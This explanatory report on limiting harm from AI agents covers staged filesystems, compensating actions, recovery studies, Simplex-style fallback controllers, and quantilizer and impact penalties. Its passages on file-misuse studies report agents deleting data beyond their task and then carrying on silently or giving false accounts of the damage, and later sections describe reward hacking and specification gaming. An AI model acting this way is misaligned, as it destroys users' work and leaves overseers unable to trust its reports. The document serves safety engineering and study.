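A rule based on this command's name would probably have allowed it, since comparing two structures sounds harmless. The danger came from one argument, the address of the shadow database. Waghmare and Sufi's registry can classify the same tool differently depending on its arguments, but someone has to write the rule for each case. Putting the shadow database on a server without access to live data would have made the mistake harmless without such a rule.

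### Staging changes until a person commits them

Grigorev's mistake was to let the deletion run without knowing what it would delete. Staging avoids this by letting an agent work on a provisional version, so that a person can see the result before it replaces the real one. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that stages every change an agent makes on a computer. They presented it at SOSP 2026, a leading operating systems conference.

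They designed it after studying the 290 public reports of file misuse from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where recoverability was known, 40% of the cases involved permanent data loss, total in 23% and partial in 17%. Another 31% were easy to recover from, for example with Git, and 29% took substantial effort. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of permanent losses among all such errors is probably lower.

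Agents were poor at reporting their own damage. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, and only later in 10%. In the remaining cases, mostly silent theft of credentials, they never noticed. A one-day waiting period or snapshot would be too short for some of these cases.

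When the agent opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and the agent edits the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent sees the project with all its changes, while the real files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.

If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also undo the return if it was a mistake. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit changes itself. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS also asks the user before letting a program open a file outside the permitted folders.

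Frequent snapshots could slow a computer down, particularly if it had to search all of them for each file. YoloFS keeps the current state separate from a journal of past changes, and it copies a file only when the agent changes it after a snapshot. In a test on the Linux source code, file operations were about as fast as on an ordinary filesystem, and committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

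Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents could use this to correct hidden damage. In each of 11 tasks, they asked an agent to run a routine command that also did something destructive, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Some commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source code the agent could not see.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look for damage. In one of those eight, it saw that a tool for checking code style had deleted two files, judged this unusual and went back to the previous snapshot.

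In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the request. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The real files were safe until the user committed the changes, so protecting them depended on the user noticing what the agent had missed. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, where one build can change thousands of files, a wrongful deletion would be much harder for either the agent or the user to notice.

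On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. OpenAI's Codex did as well without YoloFS, with 100% success and 0.4 interruptions per task. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so the results are weak evidence about long projects.

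When the user commits staged changes, YoloFS replaces the original file with the agent's copy. If a colleague has edited the original in the meantime, the commit could erase that edit unless someone merges the two versions. YoloFS also covers only files, so if a script deletes a folder and sends an email, the agent can restore the folder but not unsend the email.

### Compensating for effects outside the system

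An operator can sometimes offset an outside effect with a second action, such as a refund. If a task has several steps, the offsetting actions should run in reverse order. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer's card, books a courier and then discovers that the item is out of stock. It should cancel the courier first and then refund the card. Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described this pattern in 1987 and called it a saga.

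Several research systems apply the idea to AI agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the task, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, divides its work into limited transactions and keeps a list of the actions it has taken. It commits or reverses each transaction according to a measure of the fault's severity. A third system, Atomix, also runs an agent's tool calls as transactions.

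Compensation can go wrong in ways that restoration does not. The courier may charge a cancellation fee, or the refund may fail. The agent also needs permission to take the compensating action, which gives it a new way to cause harm. If an operator restores the agent itself to an earlier checkpoint, the agent loses its record of payments made since then and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a research system that records irreversible effects so that it can restrict such repeats.

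Compensation also works better if someone plans it before the action. Some researchers have used reversibility as a penalty in training, but POLAR leaves the model unchanged and checks each proposed call for a way back. A person first writes down which tools reverse or offset which others. To each relation they assign a weight w, between 0 and 1, for their confidence in it. If the second tool only compensates for the first, they also assign a loss l for what it cannot recover. The score of each undo step is then

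- w for an exact inverse,
- w(1 − l) for compensation,
- 0 for an irreversible effect.

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if this score is below 0.8. Suppose a flight booking has a cancellation fee, with w = 1 and l = 0.3. The score is 0.7, so POLAR blocks the booking even if every other step is perfectly reversible. POLAR identifies only a possible way to undo the call, because it does not carry out the undo to check that it works.

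Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, one of them by 0.24 points. A strict rule against irreversible actions seems to hinder capable agents more than it helps them, at least in work that consists largely of refunds and cancellations. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the test doesn't show whether the protection justified the lower scores.

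### Recovery in real use

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined the public evidence up to 9 November 2026 on recovery in 50 systems: 26 coding agents, 12 other programs for running agents over long periods, and 12 research systems. None of the 38 non-research systems offered compensation for an agent's effects on outside services. Three research systems had tested it, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using a research system's recovery guarantees in real operation.

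For the study, Hapuarachchi looked for reports of an identifiable person using one of eight recovery mechanisms in a real run, and found 128. The mechanisms included undo, checkpoints, retries, human approval, sandboxes and logs. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partially in 54 and not at all in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other ten.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
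| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Undoing the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of the agent's actions | 25 | 7 |

Some of the undo functions worked as designed and still caused a loss. When a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced the same problem in their tests. In Kilo Code, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. With some checkpoints, users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before they could resume. Logs were the only mechanism with no outright failures, since people could use them to work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

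These figures are not a failure rate, because 98 of the 128 findings rest entirely on GitHub issues, which people usually file when something breaks. Suppose users undo 1,000 edits and the undo function works 990 times. If they report half of the ten failures but only one in 500 successes, the public record will contain five failures and about two successes, so the function will seem to work 29% of the time instead of 99%. The study also counts at most one report for each mechanism in each system, so a popular function has no more weight than an obscure one.

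AI models initially coded the reports, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against the evidence. A second human coder might have distinguished partial from full recovery differently. The reports are still useful as a list of faults to test for, and an operator can test in an afternoon whether an undo function also covers sub-agents and leaves the user's own changes intact.

Published documentation often doesn't explain how to recover from an agent's actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Forty of them clearly described how an agent used its tools, but only two clearly described how anyone could recover from its actions. Some developers may have recovery functions that they don't describe publicly, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration.

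### What nobody can undo

Some harm remains no matter what the operator has saved. Disclosure always fails the third condition for restoration, because an outsider has already received the information. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an agent whose changes to a code repository can be rolled back while a message it sent stays public. If an agent leaks a password, the operator can replace it so that the old one stops working, but this does not recover data that someone has already copied with it. If the agent leaks a customer's medical history, the operator cannot replace it.

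The shop may be able to recover a mistaken payment while the money is still in the recipient's account. After the recipient has spent it, the shop may have a legal claim, but the outcome depends on the courts and on whether the recipient has anything left. The $5,000 daily cap on the shop's refund account therefore has to be set on the assumption that the money may never come back.

An operator can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. The shop could hold each outgoing email for ten minutes and send all refunds in one batch in the evening. Until they are sent, it can cancel them as easily as it could discard a staged file. Customers wait longer, and the delay is useless unless a person or a program checks the queued emails and refunds before they go out.

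Physical injury cannot be undone this way. Compensation gives an injured person money but doesn't restore their health. Waghmare and Sufi place any change to the physical state of the world in R3 or above. A self-driving car also cannot hold its movements in a queue for review. If its AI system makes a dangerous choice, something else has to take control before a collision.

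## Handing over to a simpler, trusted controller

Engineers give machines such as cars and aircraft a simple, well-tested fallback controller. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the fallback when the main controller nears the limits of safe operation. The main controller can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety guarantee depends on the monitor and the fallback.

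### Checking the state instead of the command

Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarised it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but cannot prove the same of a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item. A checker then reads through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. Users therefore always get a correctly sorted list, and errors in the fast program can only delay it.

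A monitor often can't check a steering command in this way, because whether the command is right depends on what happens afterwards. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks the state that the command would lead to, and allows the command only if the simple controller could still recover from that state.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older, simpler one can handle.

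### The recoverable set

A state can be acceptable at the moment and still lead to an unavoidable accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, so its state is admissible, but it can no longer stop in time.

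Suppose a car travels at speed v, its brakes respond after a delay t, and they then slow it at a rate b. To stop, it needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2b)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. The monitor has to switch to the brakes by the time an obstacle is 26.25 metres away. At 30 m/s the distance is 90 metres, so the monitor has to take speed into account.

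The monitor must act slightly earlier than this because it checks the car only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the car comes 1.5 metres closer between checks. The monitor must therefore switch at 27.75 metres if the car holds its speed, or at about 28.7 metres if the main controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² before the next check. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, the usual method is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

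The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If rain reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres to stop. A monitor still set to 6 m/s² would start braking 26.25 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 38 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

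One formula describes the whole recoverable set for a car approaching a wall, but for more complicated machines engineers may find only a small part of the set, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary. They can instead simulate the fallback while the machine is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test in which the monitor calculates what would happen if the main controller ran for one more interval and the fallback then took over. If any state along the way could be inadmissible, the fallback takes over immediately.

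The simulation can't go on forever, so it has to end in a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as a stopped car, a fixed-wing aircraft flying in a circle, or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The simulation also shouldn't be too long, because small errors in the model grow the further ahead it predicts.

Engineers now call this family of methods run-time assurance. Some newer designs don't require engineers to verify the fallback in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe one in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The system checks the fallback's planned commands during operation, so even the fallback can be a neural network. If a new plan fails the check, the system keeps following the last plan that passed. The researchers proved that the design is safe, and in a case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft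 even though the neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

A cautious fallback that can recover from only a small set of states leaves the main controller little room to work. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving a mobile robot several trusted fallbacks and working out during operation which states each can recover from. The robot stayed safe both when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

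The main practical benefit is that engineers have less to prove. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, they must show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. No developer can test a neural network long enough to show that directly. With a trusted fallback, the proof covers the monitor and the fallback, so engineers don't have to repeat it whenever they update the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues still expect some confidence in the main controller, since the fallback is supposed to add to that confidence.

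The proof also has conditions. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. A crash of the computer that runs both controllers could therefore disable both.

### Fallbacks in the air, in medicine and in data centres

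The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The main controller here is a human pilot, who may do anything until the predicted recovery path comes too close to the ground. The system then performs one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

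The designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system can't prevent collisions when it is off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off, much as developers turn off sandboxes that block their work. To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers asked them to fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

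Sha describes a medical pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. An overdose could be lethal, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Tandem's Control-IQ, an automated insulin delivery system for people with type 1 diabetes, uses a conventional algorithm to choose doses based on readings from a glucose sensor. It can raise or lower the steady flow of insulin and, at most once an hour, add a correction dose up to a fixed maximum. If it loses the sensor readings, the pump returns to the steady rate already in the patient's settings. The pump keeps delivering insulin because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after several hours without it.

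In 2019, Brown and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of Control-IQ in 168 people. Users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose, the main danger of too much insulin. The trial is good evidence for the whole system, but it did not compare Control-IQ with a version without caps.

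Google uses a similar arrangement for cooling data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to human operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, August 2018) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the combination that should use the least energy within the safety constraints.

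The data centre's operators set those constraints. MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* explains that the system checks each action against them before sending it from the cloud, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. If operators leave AI control, the site's ordinary rules take over. Cooling suits this method because the ordinary rules already kept the building at a safe temperature before the AI was introduced.

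Packt Hub reports average energy savings of around 30% in 2018. Human operators had found the earlier recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out, so direct control had a clear benefit. The savings show that the AI was still useful within its limits, but not how often the local controls rejected an instruction or whether any rejected instruction would have caused damage.

### Driverless cars and the minimal risk condition

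A car company could use a human driver as the fallback. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tried this in 2012 with a system that drove on motorways. According to Waymo (2020), drivers trusted the system too much and did not watch the road carefully enough to take over when needed. The company decided that its cars would need their own fallback.

The main software in Waymo's car chooses the route, speed, lane and steering within a geographic area and range of conditions that Waymo has approved. The 2020 design also has backup steering and braking, and a secondary computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. A computer failure is fairly easy to detect, but errors in how a working computer interprets the scene are harder to spot, and a second computer helps with them only if it can detect them.

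A fallback aims to bring the vehicle to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. BSI, the British standards body, defines this in *Minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. The best way to reach it depends on the situation. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop at once. ISO's international standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane.

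Neither manoeuvre guarantees a safe place to stop. The engineering body SAE defines a "minimal risk condition" broadly, and Stanford CIS (2022) sums it up as basically wherever the vehicle stops when it cannot or should not continue the trip. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a drafting change from May that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording is weaker, because a car can reduce a risk without minimising it.

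Waymo's overall safety record is very good. By June 2026, according to the company, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo adjusted the human figures for the areas where its cars drive most, but acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. Most of the improvement probably comes from the main software, because the fallback is rarely needed if the main software rarely makes dangerous choices. Crash statistics also omit some of the harm a fallback can do, such as when a stopped car delays an ambulance.

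### A fallback that moved when it should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi's software wrongly classified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

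Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering firm Exponent found when it investigated the crash for Cruise. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Together, these errors led it to keep driving instead of making an emergency stop.

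Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. In this case the car had already stopped, and pulling over made the accident much worse. The car chose its fallback using the same mistaken picture of the scene that made a fallback necessary, so the choice lacked the independence that Sha's design requires. Boeing's MCAS had a similar weakness, because one faulty sensor could trigger it.

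A fallback that moves the car needs more information than one that keeps it still, because it must first confirm that the path is clear and nobody is under the car. After a collision, sensors may be damaged and people may be lying out of view, so a sensible default is to stay put until someone has checked. Staying put delays traffic somewhat and carries a small risk of a second crash, and a designer has to weigh both against the chance of dragging someone.

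### A thousand cars waiting for help

Staying still can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

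City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000 cars, so some must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes.

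One car that waits half a minute at a junction does little harm, and Waymo says the approach had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, many cars needed the same staff at once. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive each minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait ten minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how large an emergency it could handle.

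In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking one another, so staff would have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

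Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for remote help, and has introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. Both changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could also knock out the mobile networks and leave the cars with no remote help. The problem extends beyond one night or one company. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, published in July 2026 by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a clear pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters.

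A fleet operator has to test the fallback for all its cars at once. It should ask how many cars could stop for the same reason, what they would block and how quickly people could move them.

### Office and coding tasks without a safe state

A fallback works only if it has a known safe state to aim for and enough time to reach it. Some computer tasks meet both requirements. Suppose a shop lets an AI model set its prices. A simple program can fall back on the price from the shop's old pricing rule whenever the model's price differs from it by more than 20%. The old prices may be less profitable than the model's best choices, but the program will stop a $40 kettle from selling for $4.

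Many other tasks have no point at which an agent can safely stop, or have one only if someone prepares it:

| Task | If the agent stops halfway | What would make stopping safe |
|---|---|---|
| Editing staged copies of files | The real files are unchanged | Nothing more |
| Changing the structure of a live database | The shop's software may no longer work with it | A tested way to finish or reverse the change |
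| Replacing passwords on several servers | Some programs can't log in | Keeping the old passwords valid until the end |
| Emailing a product recall to 40,000 customers | Some customers keep using a dangerous product | Another program that can finish the list |
| Defending a network during an attack | The attack continues | An emergency response that someone has already tested, such as disconnecting part of the network |
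| Advising a client on a contract | The client may already have relied on bad advice | Possibly nothing |

An earlier version of a system isn't necessarily a safe state. Knight Capital's engineers made the firm's losses worse by going back to old code. An operator has to test the fallback in the conditions where it would take over.

Speed is also a problem. A car approaches a wall gradually, so a monitor can measure the remaining distance, but an agent can go from a harmless state to an unrecoverable one in a single call, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted a production database. The monitor would have to check each call before it ran, using the same test as for a machine, which is whether the fallback could still recover afterwards. A saved copy can serve as the fallback for a deletion, but there is no fallback once information has been disclosed.

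A program can measure a car's speed or a patient's glucose, but no instrument can measure how close legal advice on a contract is to ruining a client, so the contract case lacks even a monitor. A second AI model could assess the advice, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, and nobody could verify it the way engineers verify a braking controller. The operator can still limit what the agent may do with its advice, for example by not letting it sign anything.

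## Building the limit into what the system optimises

When no instrument can measure how close a task is to disaster, a developer can still change how the agent chooses its actions. An optimising agent picks the action that scores highest on some measure of success, and that measure usually leaves out things its designer cares about. If the shop scores its agent only on customer satisfaction, the best-scoring action may be to refund every order in full. A more capable agent can find more of these gaps.

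Alignment researchers have designed agents that avoid extreme actions even when those actions score best. Some choose at random among good but ordinary actions, while others lose points for changing the world too much. These limits are part of how the agent decides, whereas a sandbox works whatever the agent decides. The limits can protect against a badly chosen goal, but they fail if the agent never properly learned them or miscalculates the effects of its actions.

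### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action when the job is done in some ordinary way, such as by a person. It also needs a score for each action and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the base probability, then picks one at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1, it only imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser that always takes the best-scoring action people might take.

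Suppose the shop wants an agent to plan its weekly promotion. The base distribution could be the promotions its staff might write, and the score could be predicted profit. A program could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 such promotions and choosing at random from the ten with the highest predicted profit.

Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, and π(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards all but a share q of the base probability and scales up the rest until it adds to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

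π(a) ≤ b(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a)c(a)

The expected harm, which combines probability and severity, is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even for kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. If one in a million ordinary promotions would ruin the shop, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a ruinous one. An ordinary optimiser would pick a ruinous promotion every time if it had the highest predicted profit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

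An older idea, satisficing, is to accept any action that scores above some threshold. The usual objection is that an agent could reach the threshold by building an unrestricted optimiser to do the task. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely do, because actions that are rare among people remain fairly rare for a quantilizer.

### Why repeated choices weaken the bound

Agents usually take many steps. If a quantilizer chooses afresh at each of n steps, each choice can make its action up to 1/q times as likely. These factors multiply, so a particular sequence of actions can become up to

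(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = (1/q)ⁿ

times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.01 and three steps, the factor is a million, so the bound says nothing about a one-in-a-million disaster.

Suppose a fraud takes three steps. At each point, an ordinary employee would take the fraudulent step 1% of the time, and so would complete the fraud one time in a million. If the fraudulent step also scores highest each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps only that 1%, so it is certain to commit the fraud.

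The quantilizer could instead choose once among complete three-step plans, which would restore the limit of one in 10,000. But it would have to plan or simulate the whole task before starting, and it would improve less on ordinary work because it would select only once. Choosing separately at each step is less of a problem for disasters that a single step can cause. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster under the base distribution, three separate choices raise the total to at most about three in 10,000.

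### Where quantilizers fall short

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. If 1% of ordinary promotions are harmful and also score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses only harmful ones. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human work are the natural source, but they contain human mistakes and may offer little guidance on tasks that people never do.

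The guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the designer's wishes into a stated score and an unstated part that the agent can learn only from demonstrations. If the unstated part can subtract any amount but add only a limited amount, quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee. If it can also add without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because large unstated benefits in some demonstrations can offset serious harms in others, and the quantilizer may select the harms without the benefits.

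Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. One agent had to get a car out of a valley but scored points for being far to the right. Another had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but scored points for leaning. The third played video pinball, where trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points in a way the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring of 901 recorded human attempts at the car task, 3,835 at the hopping task and 380 at pinball.

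The quantilizers did better than ordinary optimisers, which exploited the score in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. In these results, most of the benefit came from staying close to human behaviour and little came from selecting high-scoring attempts.

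The main practical objection to these limits is that they make the system less useful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limits on the amount of optimisation to be worth this loss, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where it is harmless. It is more favourable to training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and uses an overseer's approval of each step in place of later results. The agent then has no incentive to learn elaborate schemes whose benefits come only after many steps. The report cites a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which this training avoided multi-step cheating by language-model agents, including on a programming task. The method makes certain harmful plans less likely, so it is a form of prevention.

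### Staying close to a reference model

Developers already use a relative of the quantilizer when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. Since the predictions contain errors, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this training. With b(y) as the original probability of answer y and π(y) as the new one, the model maximises

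average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/b(y))

The sum is called the KL divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model gives answers that used to be rare.

The KL penalty protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does, because it discourages only the average change in probability, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each answer can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never has a divergence above ln 100, or about 4.6. A model with the same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 38% while keeping all other answers in their original proportions. The quantilizer could raise it to at most 0.01%.

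Whether training would push a model in such a direction depends on the errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose one answer in a trillion has an error that adds a million points to its predicted reward. If the model learns to give such an answer once in 10,000 times, its average reward rises by 100 points, while its divergence is only about 0.002. The other 9,999 answers are the same as before, so the model is no more useful. With light-tailed errors, an answer that rare might gain only 28 points. The same change would then raise the average by only 0.003 points, so the model would have to give better answers to get more reward.

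Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their result is therefore a warning about future reward sources, which they think could well be heavy-tailed. The failure they describe would mainly make a system less useful, unless the rare answers happen to be dangerous.

The penalty has a further weakness for agents because it measures changes in the probability of text, not in the text's effects. A command that empties a test folder and one that empties the live folder may differ by a single word and be almost equally likely under the original model. The penalty would then barely change if the agent switched from one to the other.

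### Penalising impact

An impact penalty measures effects directly. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), the agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its score for the task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The task score has a maximum but the penalty does not, so the agent can't justify an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well. Nobody has to list every harm in advance. An agent told to make paperclips should make a few more of them and otherwise leave the world alone.

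R is hard to define because everything an agent does changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which nobody ever switched it on. In one version, they describe each world by millions or even billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. They hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of these measurements.

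Such an agent would also refuse to do anything important, including deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing this job between two AIs. One calculates the horizontal aim of a laser and the other the vertical aim, and each assumes the other is switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss, predicts little impact on the world, and gives the correct number. This works only as long as neither AI can tell that the other is running.

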